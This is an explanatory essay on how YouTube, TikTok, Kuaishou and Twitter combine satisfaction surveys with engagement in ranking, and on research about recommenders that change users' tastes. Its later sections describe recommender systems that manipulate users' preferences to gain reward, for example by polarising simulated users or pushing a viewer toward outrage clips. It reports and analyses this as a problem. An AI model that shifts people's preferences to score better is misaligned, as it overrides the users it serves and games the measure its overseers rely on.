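*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that chose YouTube's suggestions for the next video. Other algorithms first picked a few hundred candidates. For each one, the system made one set of predictions about engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and another about satisfaction. The satisfaction category included likes and dismissals as well as ratings, so it was broader than survey answers.

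The system then multiplied the predictions, using weights that engineers had set by hand to get good results on both engagement and satisfaction. Multiplying lets a predicted rating near zero pull the whole score toward zero, whereas in the weighted sums that Facebook and X use, a very high watch time can make up for a terrible rating.

The weights, which are usually exponents in a weighted product, can still change the ranking. If watch time has an exponent of 1, the repair tutorial ranks above the compilation only when the exponent on the chance of a high rating is above about 0.36. At 0.2, the compilation ranks higher again, although viewers are much less likely to rate it highly.

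Zhao and colleagues were mainly trying to improve the predictions. When a single neural network predicts several things that have little to do with each other, what it learns about clicks may make its predictions of ratings worse. The researchers therefore gave the network several sub-networks, called experts, and had it learn a separate mix of them for each prediction. They tested this on YouTube against a smaller network without experts.

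| Network | Multiplications | Time spent on recommended videos | Satisfaction in surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no experts | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Same size, four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Larger, eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Watch time and survey ratings rose together in all three tests, so a platform doesn't always have to give up one to increase the other. But because every version already predicted satisfaction, the tests show the benefit of predicting it more accurately, not how much watch time YouTube gained or lost by using surveys at all.

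The team also tried to correct a feedback loop. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, so a model trained on clicks partly learns to favor what the previous model put first. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network to estimate the effect of position, and ignored position when ranking new videos. Time spent on recommended videos rose by 0.24%. Surveys have a similar problem, because YouTube can ask people only about videos they watched, many of which it recommended.

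YouTube later moved away from tuning the formula by hand. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, now deployed at YouTube, that learns how to combine the predictions. It chooses a whole set of recommendations at once to maximize long-term satisfaction. A learned formula can find better trade-offs than an engineer adjusting weights, but people at YouTube still have to decide what counts as satisfaction.

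### Who answers

Only about 2% of surveys get a response, and people are more likely to respond when they are satisfied, according to *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020). The researchers work at Google and don't name the platform they studied, though it is probably YouTube.

Suppose a platform sends a survey to 1,000 people who liked a video and 1,000 who didn't. If 3% of the satisfied viewers respond but only 1% of the others, it gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones. It will conclude that 75% of viewers liked the video, when the true figure is 50%. A model trained on these answers will overestimate satisfaction, especially for the kinds of viewers and videos with few responses.

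Christakopoulou and colleagues corrected for this by training a second model to predict how likely a person was to respond, and weighting each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, each satisfied answer gets a weight of about 33 and each dissatisfied answer a weight of 100, so each group counts as 1,000 people again.

The correction depends on how accurately the model predicts who will respond, using data about the viewer, the video and the situation, such as the time of day. If two viewers have the same data but only the one who enjoyed the video answers, the bias remains. The researchers also capped the weights because very large ones would have made the results erratic, and they accepted that this left some bias.

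In a live test, the correction reduced the time people spent on videos they found unsatisfying. That time fell most in the groups that answered surveys least often (less than 0.84% of those they received) and rose slightly in the groups that answered most often. This is roughly what one would hope for, since the uncorrected model had been learning mainly from people who answer often.

Response bias can also distort an A/B test, even though the platform assigns users at random. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) deals with changes that affect who responds. In the example above, if a new version of the feed irritated unhappy viewers so much that only 0.5% of them answered, the platform would get 30 good ratings and 5 bad ones. Measured satisfaction would rise from 75% to 86% without anyone being happier.

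### Ratings near the top

Most people who do answer give high ratings. Several participants in the workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues said it was hard to get anything other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. They thought "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube tried to get around this in another survey by offering mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

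The wording of the question also affects the answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?", so a platform that changes its question may change its ranking even if users' opinions stay the same.

The predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it said better results were possible in some cases. Suppose half of all answers are favorable and a model sorts videos into a better and a worse half. A correlation of 0.2 means people would rate 60% of the better half favorably and 40% of the worse half. That is a real improvement across millions of recommendations, but the model will often be wrong about a particular person and video.

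When predictions are weak and most ratings are high, valued watch time can rank videos much as ordinary watch time does. Suppose the model puts the tutorial in the better half and the compilation in the worse one. If 60% of answers are favorable in the better half and 40% in the worse, the tutorial narrowly wins, with 4.2 valued minutes to 4. If 80% of all answers are favorable and the correlation is still 0.2, those shares become 88% and 72%. The compilation then wins, with 7.2 valued minutes to about 6.2, as it did under ordinary watch time.

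A platform can reduce this information problem by asking more people or asking a harder question. Several platforms said their models worked better for some users or subjects than for others, citing cats and politics as an example, and that they might need extra surveys where predictions were poor.

Even an accurate rating of every video would miss some complaints. A viewer may enjoy each of ten celebrity videos and still think ten is too many. In 2023 YouTube also asked people about their whole homepage, including whether it had too many clickbait or celebrity videos, or too few from new topics and channels.

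### Giving no credit for doubtful videos

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter way of using predicted ratings. An earlier version appeared at a workshop in 2021. The paper describes work done at Google and, again, doesn't name the platform.

Across more than two million ratings, people generally finished more of the items they rated highly, but people who had finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings. This is good evidence that surveys contain information that watch time lacks.

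The researchers then put predicted ratings into a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over time. Here an action is a recommendation. The system values each one by

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from this recommendation, r₂ is the reward from the next one, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an ordinary version, the reward is engagement. Christakopoulou and Xu's team multiplied engagement by the predicted chance that the person would be satisfied.

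Multiplying by the predicted chance of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase the satisfying kind. The earlier calculation suggests why. If most predictions are fairly high and close together, multiplying by them changes little. The team got better results with a cutoff that set the reward to zero whenever the chance of satisfaction was below 0.75. Under that rule, the compilation, at 72%, gets no reward, while the tutorial, at 88%, keeps its 6.2 valued minutes.

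They also had to keep the model from predicting that everyone would be satisfied with everything. Because few ratings were low, they weighted low ratings three to five times as heavily as high ones in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions of each.

In a test lasting more than a month, five-star survey answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, compared with a version that learned from engagement alone. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the satisfaction model had not been trained on any of these. On the team's main measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The changes in actual answers and dislikes are more convincing, because the main measure relied on another model's predicted ratings.

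The effects are small partly because the team changed only one of several systems that suggest candidates, and a separate model still selected which candidates people saw. The paper doesn't report whether people returned more often.

In the researchers' mathematical model, a viewer's interests are part of a "state" that each recommendation can change. The reward depends on engagement and predicted satisfaction, and it has no term for whether the viewer would have wanted the change.

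### Asking what people object to

TikTok's model focuses on bad experiences. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys that appear in TikTok's feed. One asks whether people liked a video, with "neither like nor dislike" as a middle option. The other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and people who object can say why, for example because it is hateful, violent, sexually suggestive or uninteresting.

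A model predicts the chance of each complaint, and TikTok adds these predictions to its ranking formula, presumably with negative weights, since the aim is to show fewer such videos. For the first survey, the model learns to separate "I don't like it" from the other two answers, so it treats a video that leaves someone indifferent the same as one they love. TikTok's method is therefore suited to removing videos people object to. YouTube's cutoff instead groups middling videos with bad ones, so a three-star video earns no more valued watch time than a one-star video. That makes it suited to finding videos people think well of.

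Yu and colleagues found that some TikTok users were much more willing to answer than others, and they used the same kind of correction as Google's researchers. Given a random pair of answers, one saying "I don't like it" and one not, the corrected model gave the first a higher chance of dislike 77% of the time, up from 74% without the correction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among the quarter of cases in which people were least likely to answer, the correction raised the figure from 71% to about 86%.

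When TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers that a video was inappropriate by 2.06%. The fall in reports and dislikes is useful evidence because people report and dislike videos outside the survey. In a separate long-term test of a better network design, retention rose by 0.01%, or about one more returning user in 10,000, which is a modest commercial benefit even for a platform of TikTok's size.

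TikTok can't easily check whether its model ranks videos correctly for a single person, because people rarely answer surveys about several videos. Instead, it checks the rankings against the person's likes, shares, dislikes and reports. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the ambiguity that surveys were supposed to remove. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random, which their correction for response rates doesn't address.

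### Training the main model on questionnaires

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tried to do without a separate survey term. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model that learns from behavior and questionnaires at the same time. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, so it receives less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

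Survey answers are so few that clicks and watch time can drown them out. To prevent this, the researchers gave the network a small branch that learns only from the surveys. They then adapted direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. Their version uses pairs of videos in which one got a better survey answer than the other. Training pushes the main model to favor the better-rated video, and it pushes harder the weaker the model's preference for that video is compared with the survey branch's.

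Only the main model's prediction goes into the live ranking, so the questionnaires influence the scores without a survey term of their own.

Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app, on 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
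| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Forwarding videos | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

People were more satisfied and watched more, as in YouTube's 2019 tests. The researchers interpret the extra time as a sign of "sustained user value". A seven-day test is too short to establish that, since the results of YouTube's tabloid test reversed after the first few weeks.

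The timing of the question is another reason for caution. Kuaishou asks while the video is playing, once someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, to capture their immediate experience. Viewers therefore answer before they have had time to regret watching, whereas YouTube's 2017 survey asked about videos from the past week.

Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire against people's behavior. People who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people engaged less. This shows that the answers aren't just noise, but it is weaker evidence that they measure value, because a questionnaire adds most to a ranking when the answers differ from what behavior suggests, as when someone watches a video to the end and wishes they hadn't.

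### Why YouTube overrules satisfied viewers

Some viewers are very satisfied with a hoax, and better predictions can't solve this problem because a more accurate model would only get better at finding those viewers. In his 2021 post, Goodrow says that clicks, watch time, surveys and the other signals work well for music and entertainment, but that YouTube can overrule all of them to meet its responsibility to its users and society.

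YouTube uses classifiers, which are models that label videos. Human evaluators first judge a sample of videos, following public guidelines. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and YouTube consults experts such as doctors on health claims. A model learns to imitate the evaluators' judgments and applies them to every video on the site. YouTube demotes any video the model labels "borderline", meaning it comes close to breaking the rules but doesn't. For news and information, YouTube also promotes videos that score highly for authoritativeness, which is based partly on the speaker's expertise and reputation.

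YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. It says this led to a 70% drop in the time people in the United States spent on borderline videos it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube has not published the data behind this figure, but a drop of that size is far larger than any effect of the survey models. This is expected because the company was directly removing recommendations for one kind of video.

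The figure covers only part of the viewing, because people could still reach borderline videos through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. If recommendations of this kind had accounted for 40% of all borderline viewing, a 70% drop in that share would have reduced the total by 28%. By 2021 most views of borderline videos came from other sources, and YouTube's goal was to keep borderline views from its recommendations below 0.5% of all views on the site.

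Goodrow also argues that most viewers don't want borderline videos. According to YouTube's surveys, the videos satisfy very few viewers and upset many. This is a good reason not to recommend them to everyone, but it does much less to protect the few who like them, because a personalized model is designed to match videos with the people who like them. Cunningham and colleagues mention related work at YouTube on reducing the amount of "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users, for whom an average across all users would be a poor guide.

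A classifier also helps when tastes change. If someone becomes interested in conspiracy theories, their predicted satisfaction with conspiracy videos will go up, but the "borderline" label stays the same. But YouTube then has to judge what is misleading or harmful, including on questions where its evaluators may be wrong or reasonable people disagree. Goodrow says YouTube demotes such videos instead of deleting them partly because there is no clear consensus about misinformation.

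The company had commercial reasons too. Many advertisers refuse to appear next to borderline videos, so each view is, according to Goodrow, a lost opportunity to make money. That made it easier to overrule viewers on these videos than it would be on a popular kind of video that advertisers like.

### What YouTube says now

In its current help pages, which are undated, YouTube still describes using a mix of satisfaction and behavior. It says surveys help its system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time", and lists likes, dislikes and "not interested" selections as other signals. It tells creators that its algorithm aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximize "long-term viewer satisfaction".

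The second goal sounds quite different from the billion hours of daily viewing that YouTube pursued until 2016. But YouTube doesn't explain in that advice how long the long term is, or what happens when satisfaction and viewing time conflict. *YouTube algorithm loves these video metrics*, a post by the creator-tools company vidIQ, quotes YouTube product manager Rachel Alves as saying that YouTube sends "millions of surveys per month". YouTube has not published how well its model predicts the survey answers or how much weight the predictions get.

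The same advice to creators includes the claim that "the algorithm follows the audience", but Goodrow describes a case in which a recommendation also influenced what a viewer liked. His older daughter was a fan of the Vlogbrothers channel when YouTube recommended Tyler Oakley's videos to her, because many of the channel's other viewers watched him. She became such a fan of Oakley that the family later took her to meet him.

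## Why high satisfaction does not rule out induced preference change

Goodrow's daughter would presumably have given Tyler Oakley's videos five stars by the time her family took her to meet him. Her ratings would have been sincere, but they would have looked the same whether she had always been likely to enjoy such videos or had come to enjoy them through months of recommendations.

People rate videos by their current tastes, so a feed can score well on satisfaction surveys either by finding videos that suit someone or by first changing their tastes and then showing them videos that suit the new ones. Engagement metrics have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

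### Sixty videos

Suppose a viewer will watch 60 videos of equal length, and the platform counts how many the viewer rates highly, much as YouTube does with valued watch time. The viewer rates documentaries highly 70% of the time, so 60 of them produce 42 high ratings. The viewer initially rates outrage clips highly 30% of the time, but after 20 clips their taste shifts, and from then on they rate 95% of them highly. The first 20 clips produce 6 high ratings and the other 40 produce 38, for a total of 44.

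Long-horizon ranking maximizes total high ratings over all 60 videos, so it selects the clips. Short-horizon ranking compares a documentary's 70% chance of a high rating with a clip's 30% chance each time, so it selects the documentary and never starts the shift in the viewer's tastes. Judged by the viewer's original tastes, 60 clips would get only 18 high ratings, fewer than half as many as 60 documentaries.

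The clips overtake the documentaries once the horizon is longer than 52 videos. If the viewer's ratings of the clips rose to just 71%, the clips would still overtake the documentaries, but the horizon would have to be longer than 820 videos, which a heavy user might watch in a few months. Carroll, Dragan and three colleagues proved a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person can shift permanently from one set of tastes to another. If the best average score after the shift is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the shift.

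Their example is Bob, whom a feed can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes him, and he values each later one at 100. The total is zero after two videos and positive after three. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him such videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards, he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped being one.

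### Simulated viewers

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users in 2022. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle and started everyone at about 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others, so a system could get more engagement by moving users there.

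Long-horizon ranking moved preferences most and gathered users' tastes into one narrow region. Short-horizon ranking moved them the same way, but less. When the feed showed items at random, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in a different direction. The researchers then used three sets of tastes to score the items people had chosen.

| Feed | By users' tastes at the time | By their starting tastes | By the tastes they would have had with a random feed |
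|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

A firm that measured only how well the feed suited users at the time would have chosen the long-horizon version. But users would have been slightly better off with nothing, judged by their starting tastes. When the researchers made the long-horizon system also count the other two scores, its engagement fell to 5.28 but its score by starting tastes rose to 6.21.

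This simulation shows that the incentive can work as the argument predicts. It can't show how strong the incentive is on a real platform, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on it. The same is broadly true of the political simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). There, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, because it could then succeed more reliably with posts that matched their new views.

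Later work has moved a little closer to real data. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, starts with real ratings from MovieLens, a website where members rate films and get recommendations. The researchers still had to simulate how tastes would change. In their model, the platform never recommends anything harmful, but people can find harmful content elsewhere, and their tastes move toward whatever they choose.

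When a feed can change people's tastes, the version that gets the most clicks may not be the one that does the least harm. It would be if tastes were fixed, because it would keep people away from harmful content, and adding a penalty for harm wouldn't change the feed. But when tastes can change, someone who watches a lot of harmless diet videos may become curious about extreme fasting and look for advice on another site, even if they gave every video a high rating.

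### What a survey can catch

One objection to the 60-video example is that the viewer might never come to rate the outrage clips highly. People are often drawn to things they don't think much of. If watching 20 clips made the viewer more likely to click on the next one but left the share rated highly at 30%, the clips would still get only 18 high ratings. A system that ranked by ratings would keep recommending the documentaries, while one that ranked by clicks might switch to the clips.

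*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two values for each person. "Enrichment" is what the person really gets out of it, and "temptation" is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in a rating because people reflect before giving one.

For example, suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 3 for temptation, and a clip scores 3 and 9. If a person gives enrichment a quarter of the weight when choosing, the clip wins by 7.5 to 4.25, so they click on it. If they give enrichment three quarters of the weight when rating, the documentary wins by 6.75 to 4.5, so they rate it higher.

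It doesn't follow that a platform should always recommend whatever people rate highest. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it four months later, unwatched. Their method therefore takes into account how likely the person is to choose a recommendation and what they would do otherwise:

expected value = P(chosen) × enrichment + P(not chosen) × enrichment of the alternative

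Suppose someone would choose the documentary 20% of the time and otherwise do something worth 2. Recommending the documentary is then worth 3.2. Recommending a popular-science video is better, at 4.1, if the video has an enrichment of 5 and they would choose it 70% of the time. But if the alternative is studying for an exam, worth 7, recommending the documentary is worth 7.2 and recommending the popular-science video only 5.6. The less tempting recommendation is better here because the person usually declines it and studies.

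Anwar and colleagues found that this method gave simulated users more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings. They also tried it with MovieLens ratings, but they had to simulate the clicks and assume that temptation didn't affect the ratings. Their model, like the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues, keeps tastes fixed, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a feed changes what people value.

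There is good evidence from real people that the distinction matters. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict which news articles a person would "actually" want to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. For instance, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. They compared results for 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed.

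| Measure | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Found it enjoyable (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |

All participants read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. The wording of the question matters. A platform that counted clicks or asked whether an article was enjoyable would have favored the scandal, while one that asked whether it was time well spent would have favored the finance tips.

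A well-worded survey can stop a feed from exploiting a habit that the viewer regrets, even one the feed created. But it doesn't protect a viewer whose considered judgment has changed. Someone who now sincerely believes that outrage clips keep them informed will say that the time they spent watching was well spent.

### When change is welcome

The 60-video example seems sinister partly because the clips are about outrage. If they were string quartets, the numbers could be the same. The viewer would like few of them at first, hear 20, and then love nearly all of them. Most people would call this an education. Carroll and Dragan's team make the same point about Bob, whose story can be made a welcome one without changing the mathematics.

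The team also considered a cautious rule that allows a system to influence people only if every version of the person, before and after, does at least as well by their own standards as they would without the system. If the viewer would otherwise watch the documentaries, this rules out the outrage clips, because the original viewer values the clips at 18 and the documentaries at 42. But it rules out the string quartets for the same reason. In some of the team's examples, the system can satisfy the rule only by doing nothing.

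An apparent change of taste is sometimes a discovery of tastes the person already had. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) describe a consumer whose true tastes never change but who doesn't know them. After each experience, she compares how much she enjoyed it with what she expected and revises her estimates of her tastes. What she learns depends on what she tries and in which combinations. If a feed shows her cooking videos only with one very funny host, she can't tell whether she likes cooking or the host.

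More experience therefore doesn't always help a user learn. In this model, a platform that knows nothing about her tastes can slow her learning most by giving her more of the popular combinations she already gets, and can speed it up by breaking those combinations apart. A feed that gives her more of the same combinations may keep her satisfied with things she overestimates, without changing her true tastes.

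An experiment could in principle distinguish discovering tastes from changing them. If people are only discovering fixed tastes, two similar groups that start with different feeds should end up with similar preferences once both have tried a wide enough variety. If the feeds have changed their tastes, the groups' preferences may still differ. A rise in ratings from 30% to 95% could result from either discovery or change.

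Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject the idea that people have fixed tastes to be discovered. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that people form preferences by acting, by using tools and even by answering questions about what they prefer. Any feed will therefore have some influence on preferences, and they want designers to limit that influence so that, among other things, people endorse the changes on reflection. This is a sensible aim, but a platform that asks people whether they endorse a change has to ask the people it has changed, and Bob, for example, would endorse the change in his own preferences.

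### Influence without a plan

Most ranking models don't optimize for effects 60 videos later. Training a model to predict whether someone will give one video four or five stars does not reward it for making that person easier to please next month. This is probably the best reason to doubt that survey-based ranking has changed people much in the way the example describes.

This reassurance is weaker for newer systems. The recommender that Christakopoulou and Xu's team trained on predicted satisfaction counts later rewards. With no limit on the number of videos, the outrage clips earn more total reward than the documentaries if each reward counts for at least about 97.6% as much as the previous one. At 95%, the documentaries earn much more.

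In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose a long-horizon system that would be especially poor at telling a pleased user from one whose preferences have changed. The team, which included researchers at Kuaishou, wanted people to watch more per visit and come back more often. A "teacher", either a person or a program, compares two histories of use and picks the one in which activity rises, which the researchers take as a sign that the user is satisfied. If activity followed ratings in the 60-video example, the documentary viewer's activity would stay flat and the outrage viewer's would climb steeply. The teacher would pick the outrage viewer's history, and the system would learn to produce more like it.

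A firm can also select for models that influence users, even when none of the models plans ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with 20 simulated news recommenders. Each one learned only to predict the next click. Every ten steps, an outer program replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth and made small random changes to the copies' settings. These recommenders became accurate sooner than ones trained without this selection, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The outer program had selected recommenders whose users had become easier to predict.

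The researchers built their simulation so that recommending a topic always increased interest in it, which made some change certain. They found that selection added to this change, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

Firms run a similar selection process when they test several versions of a feed and keep the best. Suppose the viewer in the example watches five videos a week. In a two-week launch test, a version full of outrage clips gets 3 high ratings and the documentary version gets 7, so the firm drops the clips. In a 12-week test, the clips would have won by 44 to 42. If the firm counted only the most recent ratings, the clips would lead from the fifth week on, with 95% rated highly compared with 70% of the documentaries. The firm could end up choosing the clips without any engineer intending it or any model predicting it.

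Short launch tests give some protection against slow preference changes, because a version that does badly for two weeks rarely gets a longer trial, but they don't protect against faster ones. If the viewer's taste shifted after three clips instead of 20, the clips would win even the two-week test, by about 7.6 to 7. Small tests can also miss how publishers adapt to a new feed, as Facebook's did. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) adds that videos may fail to go viral when only a small group has the new system.

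Longer tests and longer horizons can also count against influence, because they can reveal the delayed harm from clickbait or from videos like the tabloid ones that YouTube demoted. A long test will generally filter out influence that eventually drives people away or disappoints them, but not influence like that on the outrage viewer, who keeps watching and isn't disappointed.

Short-horizon ranking can also prolong a change that something else started. If friends send the viewer 20 outrage clips, the next one has a 95% chance of a high rating, so even a system that looks only one video ahead will now recommend it. The recommender in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* similarly prolonged a change in behavior that began with a temporary campaign. To distinguish the recommender's effect from simple persuasion, the researchers looked at which categories gained space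 in people's feeds, how often people acted on what they saw, and how the effect varied between users.

### Before, just after and long after

The result of the 60-video example also depends on when the platform surveys the viewer. Suppose the viewer would rate only 40% of documentaries highly after their taste has shifted. Here is how many of the 60 videos would get a high rating at each stage.

| Whose tastes count | 60 documentaries | 60 outrage clips |
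|---|---|---|
| The viewer's before the feed | 42 | 18 |
| The viewer's just after each video | 42 | 44 |
| The changed viewer's, looking back | 24 | 57 |

When a feed has changed a viewer's preferences, surveying the viewer later makes the feed look better. This is a problem because asking after a delay was one of the strengths of YouTube's early surveys.

Later judgments do contain information that behavior lacks. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict when people will regret using social media, cites Lukoff and colleagues' study of 86,402 sessions of app use. In that study, whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but the session's length did not.

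But people regret what they did only if they now wish they had done something else. If the taste for outrage wears off during a month's vacation, a late survey will detect the regret and the clips will fall back toward 18, but if the taste lasts, there will be no regret for the survey to detect.

One possible remedy is to ask people before they watch, and they are surprisingly good at predicting their own ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, which had asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best recommender the researchers trained. Adding the forecasts to all the other information reduced the squared error of the predictions by 26%. However, people ignored 98.8% of the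 roughly three million requests. The researchers could check only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts against a later rating, and those were for films that people had gone on to watch.

These forecasts can help a platform choose the next film, but they don't show whether its earlier choices changed anyone's preferences. A viewer who has watched 40 outrage clips will expect to like the 41st and will probably be right. Recommendations had also affected MovieLens members by the time they answered. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the site's recommendations changed what members expected of films, and other studies in which people's ratings moved toward a predicted rating they had seen.

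To recover the 18 in the table, a platform would have to survey people before the feed had much chance to affect them, perhaps in their first days as users. It would then have to repeat the questions later, and also ask them of similar people who had a different feed, since tastes change for other reasons too.

Early answers are useful for detecting change, but they would make a poor permanent standard. Carroll and Dragan's team borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. A system that followed his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there. Few people who joined YouTube at 13 would want it to judge their recommendations at 23 by what they had hoped to watch at 13.

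## Experiments on feeds and people's attitudes, 2023 to 2026

A platform could test whether ranking by surveys changes people less than ranking by engagement does. It would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other, with both feeds choosing from the same posts. It would ask everyone what they wanted to see, once at the start and again after several months. It would also need a baseline group whose feed personalizes as little as possible, such as a chronological one.

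Suppose 20% of each group want outrage clips at the start. Six months later, the figure is 24% in the chronological group, 27% in the survey group and 32% in the engagement group. Compared with the chronological feed, the survey feed has raised the figure by 3 percentage points and the engagement feed has raised it by 8. How highly people rate either feed doesn't affect this calculation. At the end, the platform could give all three groups the same varied feed for a while to separate real changes of taste from discoveries.

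None of the experiments below tested how people change when a platform replaces engagement ranking with surveyed satisfaction. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) called the assumption that ranking by stated preferences leads to better outcomes for people and society "largely untested". Researchers have instead compared engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, or reordered feeds by what the posts say, and mostly asked participants about politics. Their results are still the best public evidence on how much a feed changes people.

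Much of this research didn't need a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how a browser extension can intercept posts before they reach the user, send them to a research team's server to be rescored, and display them in a new order. The main drawback is that the method works on websites but not in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

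### Twenty tweets each

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the top ten tweets from the person's personalized feed, covering the screen so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including how angry the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

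The researchers reported the differences between the engagement-ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers usually vary.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average engagement-ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the author's political opponents, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

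With the algorithm, readers felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions the team asked about. The team had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry. Platforms test their algorithms for retention, and it seemed reasonable that people would return to a feed that put them in a good mood.

The bottom row of the table is good evidence for the first complaint about engagement. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but they were less likely to want the political tweets it chose. Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets, in particular, they wanted.

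Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This "stated preference" feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. Readers also felt happier and less angry.

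But the feed was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, apparently because they didn't annoy readers. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-ranked one.

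An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion: ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side deliberately. In the potato-chip model, this would be a system 2 preference, so asking people to reflect would not remove it.

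When two tweets had the same score, the researchers tried choosing the less hostile one instead of picking at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. It adds a judgment about content to people's preferences, much as YouTube does when it demotes borderline videos.

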